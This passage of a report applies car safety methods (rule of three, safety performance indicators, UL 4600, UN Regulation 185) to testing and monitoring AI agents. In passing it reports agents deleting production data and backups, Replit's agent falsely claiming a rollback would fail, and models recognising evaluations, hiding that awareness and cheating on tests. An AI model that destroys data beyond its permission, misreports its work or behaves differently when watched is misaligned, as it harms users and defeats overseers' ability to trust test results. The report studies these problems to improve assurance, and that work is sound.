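*R* is the accepted rate of false braking. The first probability is the chance that another vehicle is close behind, the second is the chance that its driver then fails to stop, and the third is the chance that the resulting collision is bad enough to count. If these are 0.1, 0.2 and 1, one in 50 false brakings causes a collision that counts. The accepted rate of false braking therefore rises to one per 40,000 kilometres, which is much easier to test.

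Putze and colleagues find several weaknesses in this scheme. The binding clauses of ISO 21448 do not require a manufacturer to quantify risk. The example also considers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm and the developer would have to add up their risks. It treats the probabilities as known facts about traffic, but they partly depend on the car. For instance, a car that uses motorways more often will follow more lorries.

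An agent's own behaviour can likewise affect how much harm its errors do. The harm from a wrong deletion depends on whether a backup exists, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups as well.

### The rule of three

The step from a criterion to a target uses a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that a single trial ends in failure, and suppose that *n* independent trials produce no failures. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

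(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* trials would have no failures less than 5 percent of the time. A run without failures therefore gives 3/*n* as an upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, the bound is 1 in 100. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

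ISO 21448 uses the same formula with distance in place of trials. The emergency brake needs 3 × 40,000 = 120,000 kilometres without a false braking, compared with 6 million under the stricter limit. Betschinske and colleagues explain that a single false braking fails the test. The company cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because extra chances would let more bad systems pass. It can allow for failures only by planning a longer test in advance. Allowing one failure raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, and allowing two raises it to 6.3.

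*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the calculation to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about twelve and a half years.

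Waymo has since driven almost that far. In September 2026, Waymo reported 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. That implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles.

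This is strong evidence about injuries in the places where Waymo operates, though analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The evidence about deaths is weaker. At one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than four deaths over the same distance, so even a large difference could be partly luck. RAND's calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo's software and cities changed over those miles.

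No shortcut has replaced testing self-driving cars on the road. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance the cars must be driven and found substantial shortcomings in all of them.

### Clean runs for a software agent

Suppose the airline accepts one harmful outcome per 100,000 requests. By the rule of three, its agent needs about 300,000 runs without a harmful outcome to show that it meets this limit. If a run takes two minutes and costs 20 cents (both invented figures), 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in ten hours for $60,000. The airline could therefore afford to run these tests on a copy of its booking system, while self-driving car developers could never afford the equivalent testing on roads.

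A good agent may still fail this test. One with a true rate of half the limit, or 1 in 200,000, has a 78 percent chance of at least one harmful outcome in 300,000 runs. Wiesbrock gives a formula for a test that allows some failures and limits the chances of failing a good agent and of passing a bad one. To pass this agent 95 percent of the time, and an agent exactly at the limit only 5 percent of the time, the airline would need about 3.2 million runs. These would cost over $600,000, which a large company could afford.

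The calculation also needs a unit of exposure, which defines what counts as one trial. For cars, the unit is a mile driven. An agent's runs can vary widely in length. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a 10-step run has a risk of about 1 in 100,000 and a 500-step run about 1 in 2,000, so a clean record on short runs is poor evidence about long ones. For the airline agent, a passenger's request is a sensible unit because requests take a similar number of steps. The coding agent needs a unit based on actions that can cause harm directly, such as commands that change live data. No single unit suits the general assistant, whose developer would have to measure payments, messages and deletions separately.

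Public incident records rarely contain enough information to calculate an accident rate. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that public crash reports on self-driving cars lack exposure figures such as miles travelled. The public accounts of the deletions at SaaStr and PocketOS show that such accidents happen, but not how many similar tasks went well, so nobody can calculate a rate from them either.

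### Which people to compare the agent with

Showing that an agent has a positive risk balance requires data on people doing the same work. In the airline's invented safety case, the agent made 6 wrong actions in 2,000 past requests and the staff made 8. These counts are too small to establish a positive risk balance, because the 95 percent upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 12 per 2,000, which is worse than the staff's result.

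The airline's safety case may also contain a risk subsidy, because a clerk checks every refund the agent makes before the airline sends the money. If nobody checked the staff's refunds, the clerk could account for all of the agent's improvement over the staff. A fair comparison would have a clerk check refunds from both the agent and the staff, or from neither.

The coding agent's baseline depends on which programmer the company compares it with. A new employee with a password to the live database sets a much lower standard than an experienced database administrator. The general assistant has hardly any baseline, because nobody records how often people pay the wrong bill or email the wrong person.

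Even a correct baseline can mislead if the agent changes how much work gets done. Koopman and Widen observe that robotaxis as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths by drawing passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. An assistant with half its owner's error rate will cause five times the losses if it makes ten times as many purchases. The assistant would have a positive risk balance per purchase but a higher total risk, so a standard for agents should require both figures.

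### When the mix of tasks changes

The airline agent's error rate rose when group bookings became more common. A change in the mix of tasks can have a larger effect when some tasks are far more dangerous than others. Suppose the coding agent causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 tasks that involve deletion and 1 of every million that don't. The table gives the expected number of harmful outcomes per million tasks.

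| Share of deletion tasks | Harm from deletion tasks | Harm from other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.9 | 100.9 |

The total rises about ninefold, although the agent has not changed. This could happen within a week if the company decided to clean up its old data. The problem is milder for cars. Their risk also varies with weather and traffic, but rewording a request to an agent can make its task a thousand times more dangerous.

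If the company knows the new mix of tasks and recorded its existing results by type of task, it can recalculate the average from those results. Wiesbrock recommends this for test sets that do not match real use, and warns that the level of confidence changes too.

A better solution is to set a separate target for each kind of task. ISO 21448 allows something similar for cars. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers divide an overall criterion into validation targets for classes of scenario. The coding agent's developer could assume that deletions never exceed 10 percent of tasks and assign them half of the accepted risk. If the overall limit were harm in 1 in 100,000 tasks, harm could then occur in at most 1 in 20,000 deletion tasks and 1 in 180,000 other tasks.

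Each target has its own chance of error, and Betschinske and colleagues explain that these chances add up. For 95 percent confidence overall, the developer can require 97.5 percent for each part, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 3.7. The agent would then need about 74,000 clean runs on deletions and 664,000 on other tasks. The total is more than twice the original 300,000, but the result holds for any mix with up to 10 percent deletions. The agent in the table would almost certainly fail the deletion test, and its developer would learn where to add a guard.

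### When all copies share one model

The rule of three also requires independent trials. Suppose the developer writes 3,000 test tasks and runs each one 100 times. If success depends mainly on the task, the repeats add little information. In the extreme case, where an agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task, 300,000 runs without a failure support a bound of only 1 in 1,000.

Deployed copies of an agent can all fail at once for the same reason. Koopman and Widen raise this concern about self-driving cars, since every car in a fleet has the same computer driver and a bad update or power cut can affect hundreds at once. Human workers rarely fail together like this, because they don't all misread a new form in the same way.

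Suppose the airline agent handles a million requests a day and harms nobody on an ordinary day. Once in 1,000 days, a partner changes the format of its fare data, and the agent issues wrong refunds in 1 percent of that day's requests. The average rate of harm is exactly 1 in 100,000 requests, but all 10,000 harmful outcomes occur on one day. A test on an ordinary day would find no harm even if the bad days were ten times as common, and more runs on the same day would not help. The airline would have to test the agent with deliberate changes to its data, prices and partner systems, and limit the total refunds that all copies of the agent together can issue in an hour.

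Shared failures also weaken arguments from redundancy. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, both will fail in the same case once in a million, and testing each one separately takes far fewer trials than testing the pair. Betschinske and colleagues accept this reasoning only where the two have no failure modes in common. A second copy of the model therefore does not qualify. A guard written in ordinary code is more likely to qualify, because text that confuses the model cannot make the guard fail in the same way.

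### When the agent suspects a test

Unlike an emergency brake, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports experiments in which models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers reduced their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. Hobbhahn's employer, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a model able to deceive could appear harmless in tests and behave differently afterwards (Apollo Research, 2026).

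Models have become good at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute results that Anthropic published with its model Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for its predecessor. It disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent, so testers who rely on such disclosures will miss most cases.

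Earlier figures were lower. Hobbhahn reports awareness rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. These figures may not measure the same thing as those for Opus 4.6, so they do not necessarily form a trend. Apollo Research expects awareness to become harder to detect because more capable models will probably conceal it better.

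If an agent recognised 80 percent of 300,000 test runs as tests, and those runs had to be discarded as evidence, the rule of three would support a bound of only 1 in 20,000 from the remaining 60,000, rather than 1 in 100,000. This is pessimistic, because an agent may recognise a test and still behave as it would in service. Routine tests may also be harder to recognise than safety evaluations, which often involve unusual temptations, whereas a rebooking request looks much the same in a test as in service. Recognising a test probably matters least for simple errors that a model cannot choose to avoid, such as confusing two flight numbers, and most for rules it can choose to break, such as a ban on touching live data.

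The airline can reduce the problem by replaying real requests on an exact copy of its systems. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service. If the agent asks for confirmation twice as often in tests, it is acting more cautiously there than it does with passengers, so a clean test record is weaker evidence that it is safe in service.

### Making simulation credible

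Simulated runs are useful evidence only if the simulation resembles the world in the ways that matter. ISO/PAS 34506, published in 2026, gives car developers a common method for showing this. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the method qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: how well the simulation performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can use the standard to support the evidence they submit under UN Regulation 185, a new automated driving rule that requires them to show that their test environments are credible. The standard's principles are meant to apply to ships and aircraft too.

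The same checks would apply to the airline agent. To check performance, the airline could run last month's requests through the simulation and see whether the same errors occur as in service. A review of development would cover who wrote the simulated passengers and whether the agent's developer had seen the test tasks in advance. For usage, an assessor would ask whether the simulation includes the kinds of requests the airline's claim covers. A simulation of single bookings, for example, provides no evidence about group bookings.

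CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over several turns to solve complex problems, such as debugging software. The results can help a developer choose a model, but they do not give a failure rate for an airline's own agent, which has different tools and instructions and receives a different mix of requests.

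Cheating can undermine any of these tests, since an agent that passes without doing the task produces a false clean run. CAISI used a transcript analysis tool to search its old test records for such cases. NIST, its parent agency, advises testers to close loopholes in their tasks, state the rules clearly and publish how they checked for cheating. UK AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

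If the checker detects only a fraction *s* of harmful outcomes, the rule-of-three bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *s*). For 300,000 apparently clean runs, a checker that catches half of them raises the bound from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000. The airline can estimate *s* by planting known errors, as it did when it tested its clerks. Agent testers have published advice on these matters, but they seem to have no agreed qualification scheme comparable to the car standard.

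Even a credible simulation contains only situations that someone has recorded or imagined. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) considers a company that simulates 10 billion miles using data from 100 million miles of real roads. If there are 1,000 kinds of rare event and each occurs once per 100 million miles, about 370 of them will be missing from the data. Together, the missing kinds will occur about once every 270,000 miles, and simulating more miles from the same data will not reveal them. Koopman and Wagner conclude that a company has to release its cars with some uncertainty about their safety and reduce it through measurement in service, supported by careful engineering and a strong safety culture.

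The airline can copy its booking system exactly, so the events missing from its simulation will mostly come from passengers and partner companies. The general assistant's developer would have to simulate the open web, including strangers who reply to the assistant's emails and websites that do not exist yet. Runs without failures on simulated websites can put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate for similar sites, but not for the whole web.

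## Monitoring after release and the effect of updates

A safety case describes a system and its surroundings at the time of testing, and both can change after release. UL gives an example in the scope of UL 4600, in which a car's operational design domain excludes snow but unforecast snow can still fall during a trip. The safety case therefore includes the argument that the car can stop in its lane, and that snow is rare enough in its city to make the risk of occasional stops acceptable. If snow becomes more common there, that argument may no longer hold, even if the car has not changed.

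UL 4600 covers a product's whole life, including data from the field, software updates, and changes in the environment such as new kinds of objects on the road. The manufacturer has to keep the safety case true while the product is in use. It also needs a way to detect when a claim stops being true, because this can happen "without an obvious failure", as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns about robots.

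### Safety performance indicators

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the manufacturer has to find the gap in the argument.

An SPI differs from an ordinary performance measure because it has a threshold and is attached to a claim. Smooth cornering matters to passengers, but it may have little to do with crashes. A camera's rate of missed pedestrians is not an SPI by itself either, because the danger of a 1 percent miss rate depends on whether other sensors detect the people the camera misses. For the airline agent, average conversation length is an ordinary performance measure. Wrong actions per thousand requests becomes an SPI once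 the airline sets a threshold of four, its staff's error rate, and attaches it to the claim that the agent does no worse than the staff.

An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which makes one car stop or slow down when something goes wrong. Some violations can be detected only from a whole fleet's history. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within the limit.

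Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, can give warning before a loss. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. Fratrik and Nneji add that indicators should test the safety case's assumptions as well as the system's behaviour.

### Indicators that check the other indicators

UL 4600 gives many examples of SPIs but often leaves unstated why a set of them would keep a safety case true. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, write out that argument. Its top claim is that the company uses SPIs to keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three sub-claims support it:

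- The company has defined enough indicators. Lagging ones capture every loss and near miss, leading ones give warning in time, and together they cover the important parts of the safety case.
- The company collects violations reliably and analyses them promptly, including their root causes.
- The company responds adequately. It may change the safety case, the system or its operation, for instance by lowering the cars' speed or grounding the fleet.

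They then look for ways the argument could fail. A claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a response may come too late. To detect such failures, they propose eight "meta-SPIs", which check the other indicators.

Two of these concern coverage. One detects losses that no lower-level indicator predicted, and the other detects violations of high-level claims that none predicted. Three detect problems with analysis, when new violations arrive before the company has finished analysing the old ones, when nobody can find a cause, or when violations recur and the data don't indicate what has changed. The last three detect failed responses, when the same violation returned, the revised indicators still gave no warning, or restricting the system did not help.

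Ratiu and colleagues call this an initial step and have yet to validate the meta-SPIs. The two meta-SPIs for coverage also react only after something important has gone wrong, so they can reveal a missing indicator but can't prevent the first loss. For software agents, the meta-SPI for unexplained violations would probably trigger often, because engineers can rarely trace a language model's behaviour to a cause. A developer should decide in advance how to respond, for example by reducing the agent's permissions until someone finds an explanation.

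### Four indicators for the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent receives 10,000 tasks a week, about 500 of which involve deletion, and has a read-only password to the live database. Its safety case might include these indicators, which are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Measurement | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 deletion task in 20,000 causes harm | Harmful outcomes in the last 20,000 deletion tasks | Four or more |
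| At most 10 percent of tasks involve deletion | Share of deletion tasks each week | Above 10 percent |
| The agent rarely tries to change live data | Commands that the live database refuses each week | More than two |
| Programmers read changes before approving them | Share of approvals given within five seconds | Above 5 percent in a week |

The first indicator is lagging. In 20,000 deletion tasks, an agent exactly at the limit would cause one harmful outcome on average, and four or more only about 2 percent of the time, so a violation is unlikely to be due to chance. But the company needs 40 weeks to accumulate that many tasks, while the other three indicators can give warning within a week.

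Suppose the database rejects nine commands in one week, which violates the third indicator. Nobody loses data, and the agent completes as many tasks as before. The violation still matters because the safety case relied on both the model's restraint and the read-only password, and the model's restraint is weaker than described. The company stops giving the agent tasks that involve the live database while engineers read the logs.

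The engineers find that eight of the nine commands followed a query that returned nothing. The supplier of the query tool had recently replaced the message "no matching records" with a blank reply. In 1,000 reruns with the blank reply, the agent tries to change data 12 times, compared with once in 1,000 reruns with the old message. The engineers change the harness to restore the old message.

The engineers also update the safety case by adding the tool's version to the evidence for the third claim and a new side-claim that the tool's replies keep the form the company tested. A new indicator supports the side-claim by comparing the replies to 20 standard queries with stored copies every day. The engineers also add empty results to the hazard log and the regular tests. If refused commands exceed the threshold again, a meta-SPI will show that the fix was inadequate.

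### Changes the deployer does not control

A car maker decides when its fleet gets new software and can test the software first. UL 4600 requires the car maker to mitigate the risks of each update and to consider whether the safety performance indicators (SPIs) need updating too. But a company that deploys an agent may not know that the agent has been updated. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) lists four parts of an agent that can change without the company's knowledge: the model, the interfaces of its tools, the protocols that connect them, and reusable packages of skills.

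In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers disclose about changes to their models. All nine offer dated or versioned model names, but only five document a name that lets customers stay on one version. Only two publish a list of which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the general name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of its model. No provider published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. The study relied on public information and a single rater's scores. It measured disclosure, so it does not show how often unannounced changes occur.

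Other studies have found changes in behaviour under an unchanged name. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They used a general name, which the provider can point at newer versions. A change under a dated name is more worrying, and *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports one. An experiment with a 2024 version of GPT-4o found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight runs in June. The paper infers a silent update, without access to OpenAI's systems to confirm it, but a deployer would have the same problem whatever the cause.

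A single changed answer is weak evidence that a model has been updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and treats this as a sign of a silent change. But a language model's output can vary from run to run even when the model stays the same. An earlier study found that the same version gave inconsistent answers in 2.8 percent of cases for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 percent for GPT-4.

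The model and the tools are still part of the item, so the deployer's safety case has to cover changes that other companies make to them. The deployer has three options. It can stay on one version, most reliably by downloading a model whose files are public and running it on its own computers. It can test for changes. Or it can design the system so that safety does not depend on the part that may change, as with the read-only password.

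Websites fit less well because the general assistant's developer has no contract with most of them and cannot keep them at one version. It makes more sense to treat them as part of the environment and assume that any page may change at any time.

### Which evidence survives an update

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that updates by an outside supplier break the assumption that a configuration stays fixed after certification. Repeating all the certification work after every change would be wasteful. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration it came from, what it depends on and when it expires. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Nobody has tested the scheme in practice, but it is easy to apply to the airline's safety case.

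| Evidence | After a change of model | After the payment service changes its replies |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the harness code that limits the agent to one booking | Still valid | Still valid, except for the code that handles payments |
| 6 wrong actions in 2,000 past requests | No longer valid | No longer valid for refunds |
| Clerks found 47 of 50 planted errors | Doubtful, because the new model's errors may be harder to notice | Still valid, if clerks see the same information |

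The review of the harness remains valid when the model changes because it never depended on the model's output. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves a similar result for AI systems that perform statistical analyses. If the developer has validated a rule that holds for every path the model is permitted to take, a new model needs no further evidence as long as the permitted paths stay the same. This is a strong practical argument for guards, since a company that relies on the model's good judgement has to collect its evidence again each time the model changes.

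At the invented prices used earlier, the airline could at least afford to repeat its 300,000 test runs every month, which would cost $720,000 a year.

A cheaper test can show whether the full set is necessary. *RADE* (2026) suggests giving the old and new versions the same requests and measuring how often they choose a different kind of outcome:

*D* = P(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the kind of outcome version *t* produces, such as an answer, a refusal or a handover to a person. The airline should first run the old version twice on the same requests to see how often its outcomes differ between runs. *D* also doesn't measure changes in content, so it stays the same if both versions answer a question about refunds but only the new one answers it wrongly.

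Regular tests matter most for unannounced updates. *Recursive Governance* (2026) would suspend an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the deployer has revalidated it. That helps only if the deployer knows about the change. Suspending the airline agent would also leave 40 employees to handle every passenger. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends scheduled checks as well as checks after known changes. The scheduled checks would also catch some unannounced changes.

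For systems that keep changing, Lee and colleagues offer an argument pattern that claims a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The argument relies partly on finding no statistically significant decline from the previous version or from another system. Comparing only with the previous version is risky, because ten updates that each raise the error rate by 5 percent would together raise it by 63 percent, yet each increase might be too small to be statistically significant. The developer should also compare each version with the one it originally assessed.

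### Safety cases that update themselves

Live data can also change the safety case automatically. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed such "dynamic safety cases" in 2015. According to Lee et al., Cârlan et al. (2024) extended the idea to AI by using safety performance indicators (SPIs) and "Checkable Safety Arguments" to link claims to live measurements.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how such an update could work for an aircraft that uses a learned vision system to follow the centre line while taxiing. A safeguard disengages the vision system when it goes wrong. In their invented figures, this works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 24/32 = 0.75. Later, to get aircraft off the runway faster, the operator lets the vision system run longer before disengaging it. The safeguard then fails, by its original definition,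 in 4 of 10 taxi operations. Adding the new results to the old gives

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.71

In the data, runway markings also appear to be obscured more often than expected. Together, the two changes raise the estimated chance of leaving the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, although no accident has happened and the official risk category is the same. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 per 100,000, which exceeds the approved level.

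Denney and Pai use the term "practical drift" for what happens when operators relax one protection after another to improve performance, and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. The same could happen if programmers gradually raised the number of steps the coding agent runs between checkpoints from 50 to 500. The prototype tool uses only the best estimate of each probability and doesn't account for the uncertainty around it, which is considerable after ten operations.

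Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, do represent uncertainty. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For *r* observations that support the claim and *s* that contradict it,

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

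One example is a system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. In service, the monitoring method examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the system misses at least half the nearby cones in a frame. Frames without violations raise belief slowly, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. In simulated drives, belief fell after violations and then slowly recovered.

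The penalty is deliberately harsher than ordinary probability theory would justify, so the result works better as an alarm than as the probability that the claim is true. The method assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, and it depends on well-chosen thresholds. It could count missed cones only because the simulator supplied the position of every cone, information a real car does not have. An agent's harness can identify some events this reliably, such as a refused database command, but not others, such as an email that its recipient should never have seen.

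Automatic updates also affect only the claims that have indicators. The airline's original safety case overlooked false advice about refunds, so confidence in a self-updating version could have risen every week while passengers lost money. Someone still has to look for hazards that the safety case leaves out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case will stay valid, and that the safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

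### Logs, rollback and harms nobody records

Agents are easier to monitor than cars in some respects. The harness can record every input, tool call and result, so the airline can replay last week's requests on a new version before any passenger uses it. If problems appear later, the airline can return to the previous version within minutes, provided the supplier still offers it.

Restoring an old version of an agent does not undo what the new version did, and an agent that keeps notes between tasks may still act on bad information it saved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends saving checkpoints of the agent's memory so that developers can restore it too. It also calls for monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports. Such reports can be false, as when Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

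Logs are useful only if someone checks them in time. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare website in June 2026, but the company did not learn of it until August.

Some harms leave no obvious trace in a log. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant that was instructed to recommend non-stop flights first but sometimes fails to do so after an unannounced model update. The software reports no error, and the company notices only weeks later, when customer satisfaction falls. False advice about refunds is even harder to detect, because nothing in the log marks the sentence as false, and the passenger may buy the $900 ticket elsewhere and never complain.

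The airline could have employees check a random sample of conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains false advice, a weekly sample of 200 has only an 18 percent chance of including any false advice. A second program could check every conversation against the refund rules, but it would need testing too.

The general assistant's developer has fewer options, because checking samples would mean reading users' private email and bank records. The developer can count payments and messages without reading them, but those counts do not show which ones were mistakes. It would learn of many errors only if a user complained, and the user may never find out that, for example, a private file went to the wrong friend.

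## Independent assessment, certification and legal approval

A developer that monitors its own agent also decides which errors to look for and whom to tell about them, so a buyer or a government may want someone else to examine the agent before relying on it. People call almost any such examination "certification", but independent assessment, certification and legal approval are separate acts that support different conclusions.

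| Act | Question | With the airline agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing an argument | Does the safety case support its conclusion? | An assessor notices that no sub-claim covers false advice about refunds | A list of gaps for the airline to close |
| Certifying conformity | Does the product or company meet every requirement in a named document? | A laboratory checks the agent against a published list | A certificate the airline can show to customers |
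| Approving by law | May the company sell or use the product? | A ministry reviews the agent and permits it | Permission, which the ministry can withdraw |

Independent assessment, certification and legal approval do not imply one another. A laboratory could certify the airline agent against a list that omits false advice, and a ministry could approve it without reading any safety argument. Certification also has another meaning in American car law. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that authorities in the European Union test and approve a vehicle before anyone may sell it, whereas manufacturers in the United States "self-certify", meaning they declare that their own vehicles comply.

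### What a UL 4600 assessment leaves open

UL 4600 requires an independent assessment of the argument in the safety case. The assessor checks that the safety case is complete and, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, traceable, meaning that a reader can follow each claim to its evidence. For example, an assessor might take the claim that the airline agent can reach only one passenger's booking and look up the code review behind it, without having to repeat the review. If the review covered last year's harness, it no longer supports the claim.

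The assessment report describes how fully the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not the contents of the safety case. If one airline accepts one harmful outcome per 100,000 requests and another accepts one per 1,000, both could have complete and traceable safety cases, and their reports might look the same. A developer may also claim conformance with an older edition of the standard during a reasonable transition period, so a buyer should ask which edition the assessor used.

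The organisation that publishes UL 4600 does not sell assessments, but UL Solutions, a separate for-profit company, does. Its *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* advertises the standard as a basis for both certification and self-assessment. A developer can therefore buy a certificate, although UL 4600 does not require one. The certificate would record the assessor's opinion that the safety case conforms to the standard, but no government would have to accept it as permission to operate.

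### The UN rules: a safety case as a condition of approval

Governments have since given the safety case legal force. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, which is a set of procedures for managing risk throughout a product's life. It must also monitor its cars in service, fit them with data recorders and show that its test environments are credible. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

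The manufacturer brings this material together in a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence. The draft that Sidley analysed required the safety case to show that the car is free from unreasonable risk, and it set no numerical performance limits. It also required the manufacturer to describe the car's operational design domain, including its roads, weather and traffic.

Several paragraphs of the regulation concern coverage, which is how fully the tests represent the situations a car may meet. The manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that its tests cover the operational design domain and its boundaries reasonably well. Assessors then consider the results from simulation, test tracks and public roads together. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes these paragraphs and concludes that miles driven are not evidence. The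 quoted paragraphs don't go that far, and Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage.

An airline could meet a similar rule. If its agent handles six kinds of request in two languages, and the payment service may be working, slow or down, there are 36 combinations, and the airline can set a minimum number of test runs for each. The developer of the general assistant has no such list of tasks, so it cannot calculate what share its tests cover.

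The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, which give them different effects. UN Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties. Under this regulation, a government's type approval authority reviews the safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Countries in the 1958 agreement then accept one another's approvals without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

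The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, Canada and China. It involves no mutual recognition, and a designated assessor may review the safety case. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin incorporating some or all of such a regulation into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice. According to Sidley, the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its own regulations.

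The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless at least 13 of the 62 parties (more than one-fifth) object by the end of January 2027. This official timetable is later than the one reported by UN News, which expected the rules to enter into force within about a month. The forum's working group has already asked for permission to draft amendments to both versions. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists January 2029 as the deadline for final proposals.

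These rules share their main ideas with UL 4600 and ISO 21448 but do not seem to require either standard. Neither standard appears in NHTSA's outline of the draft or in the paragraphs that Foretellix quotes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked NHTSA to recognise compliance with ISO 21448 and similar standards as meeting the corresponding UN requirements. That request would have been unnecessary if the draft already recognised it. A manufacturer with a safety case written to UL 4600 has probably done much of the work needed to comply, but it still has to show that it meets the UN text.

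### China and the United States

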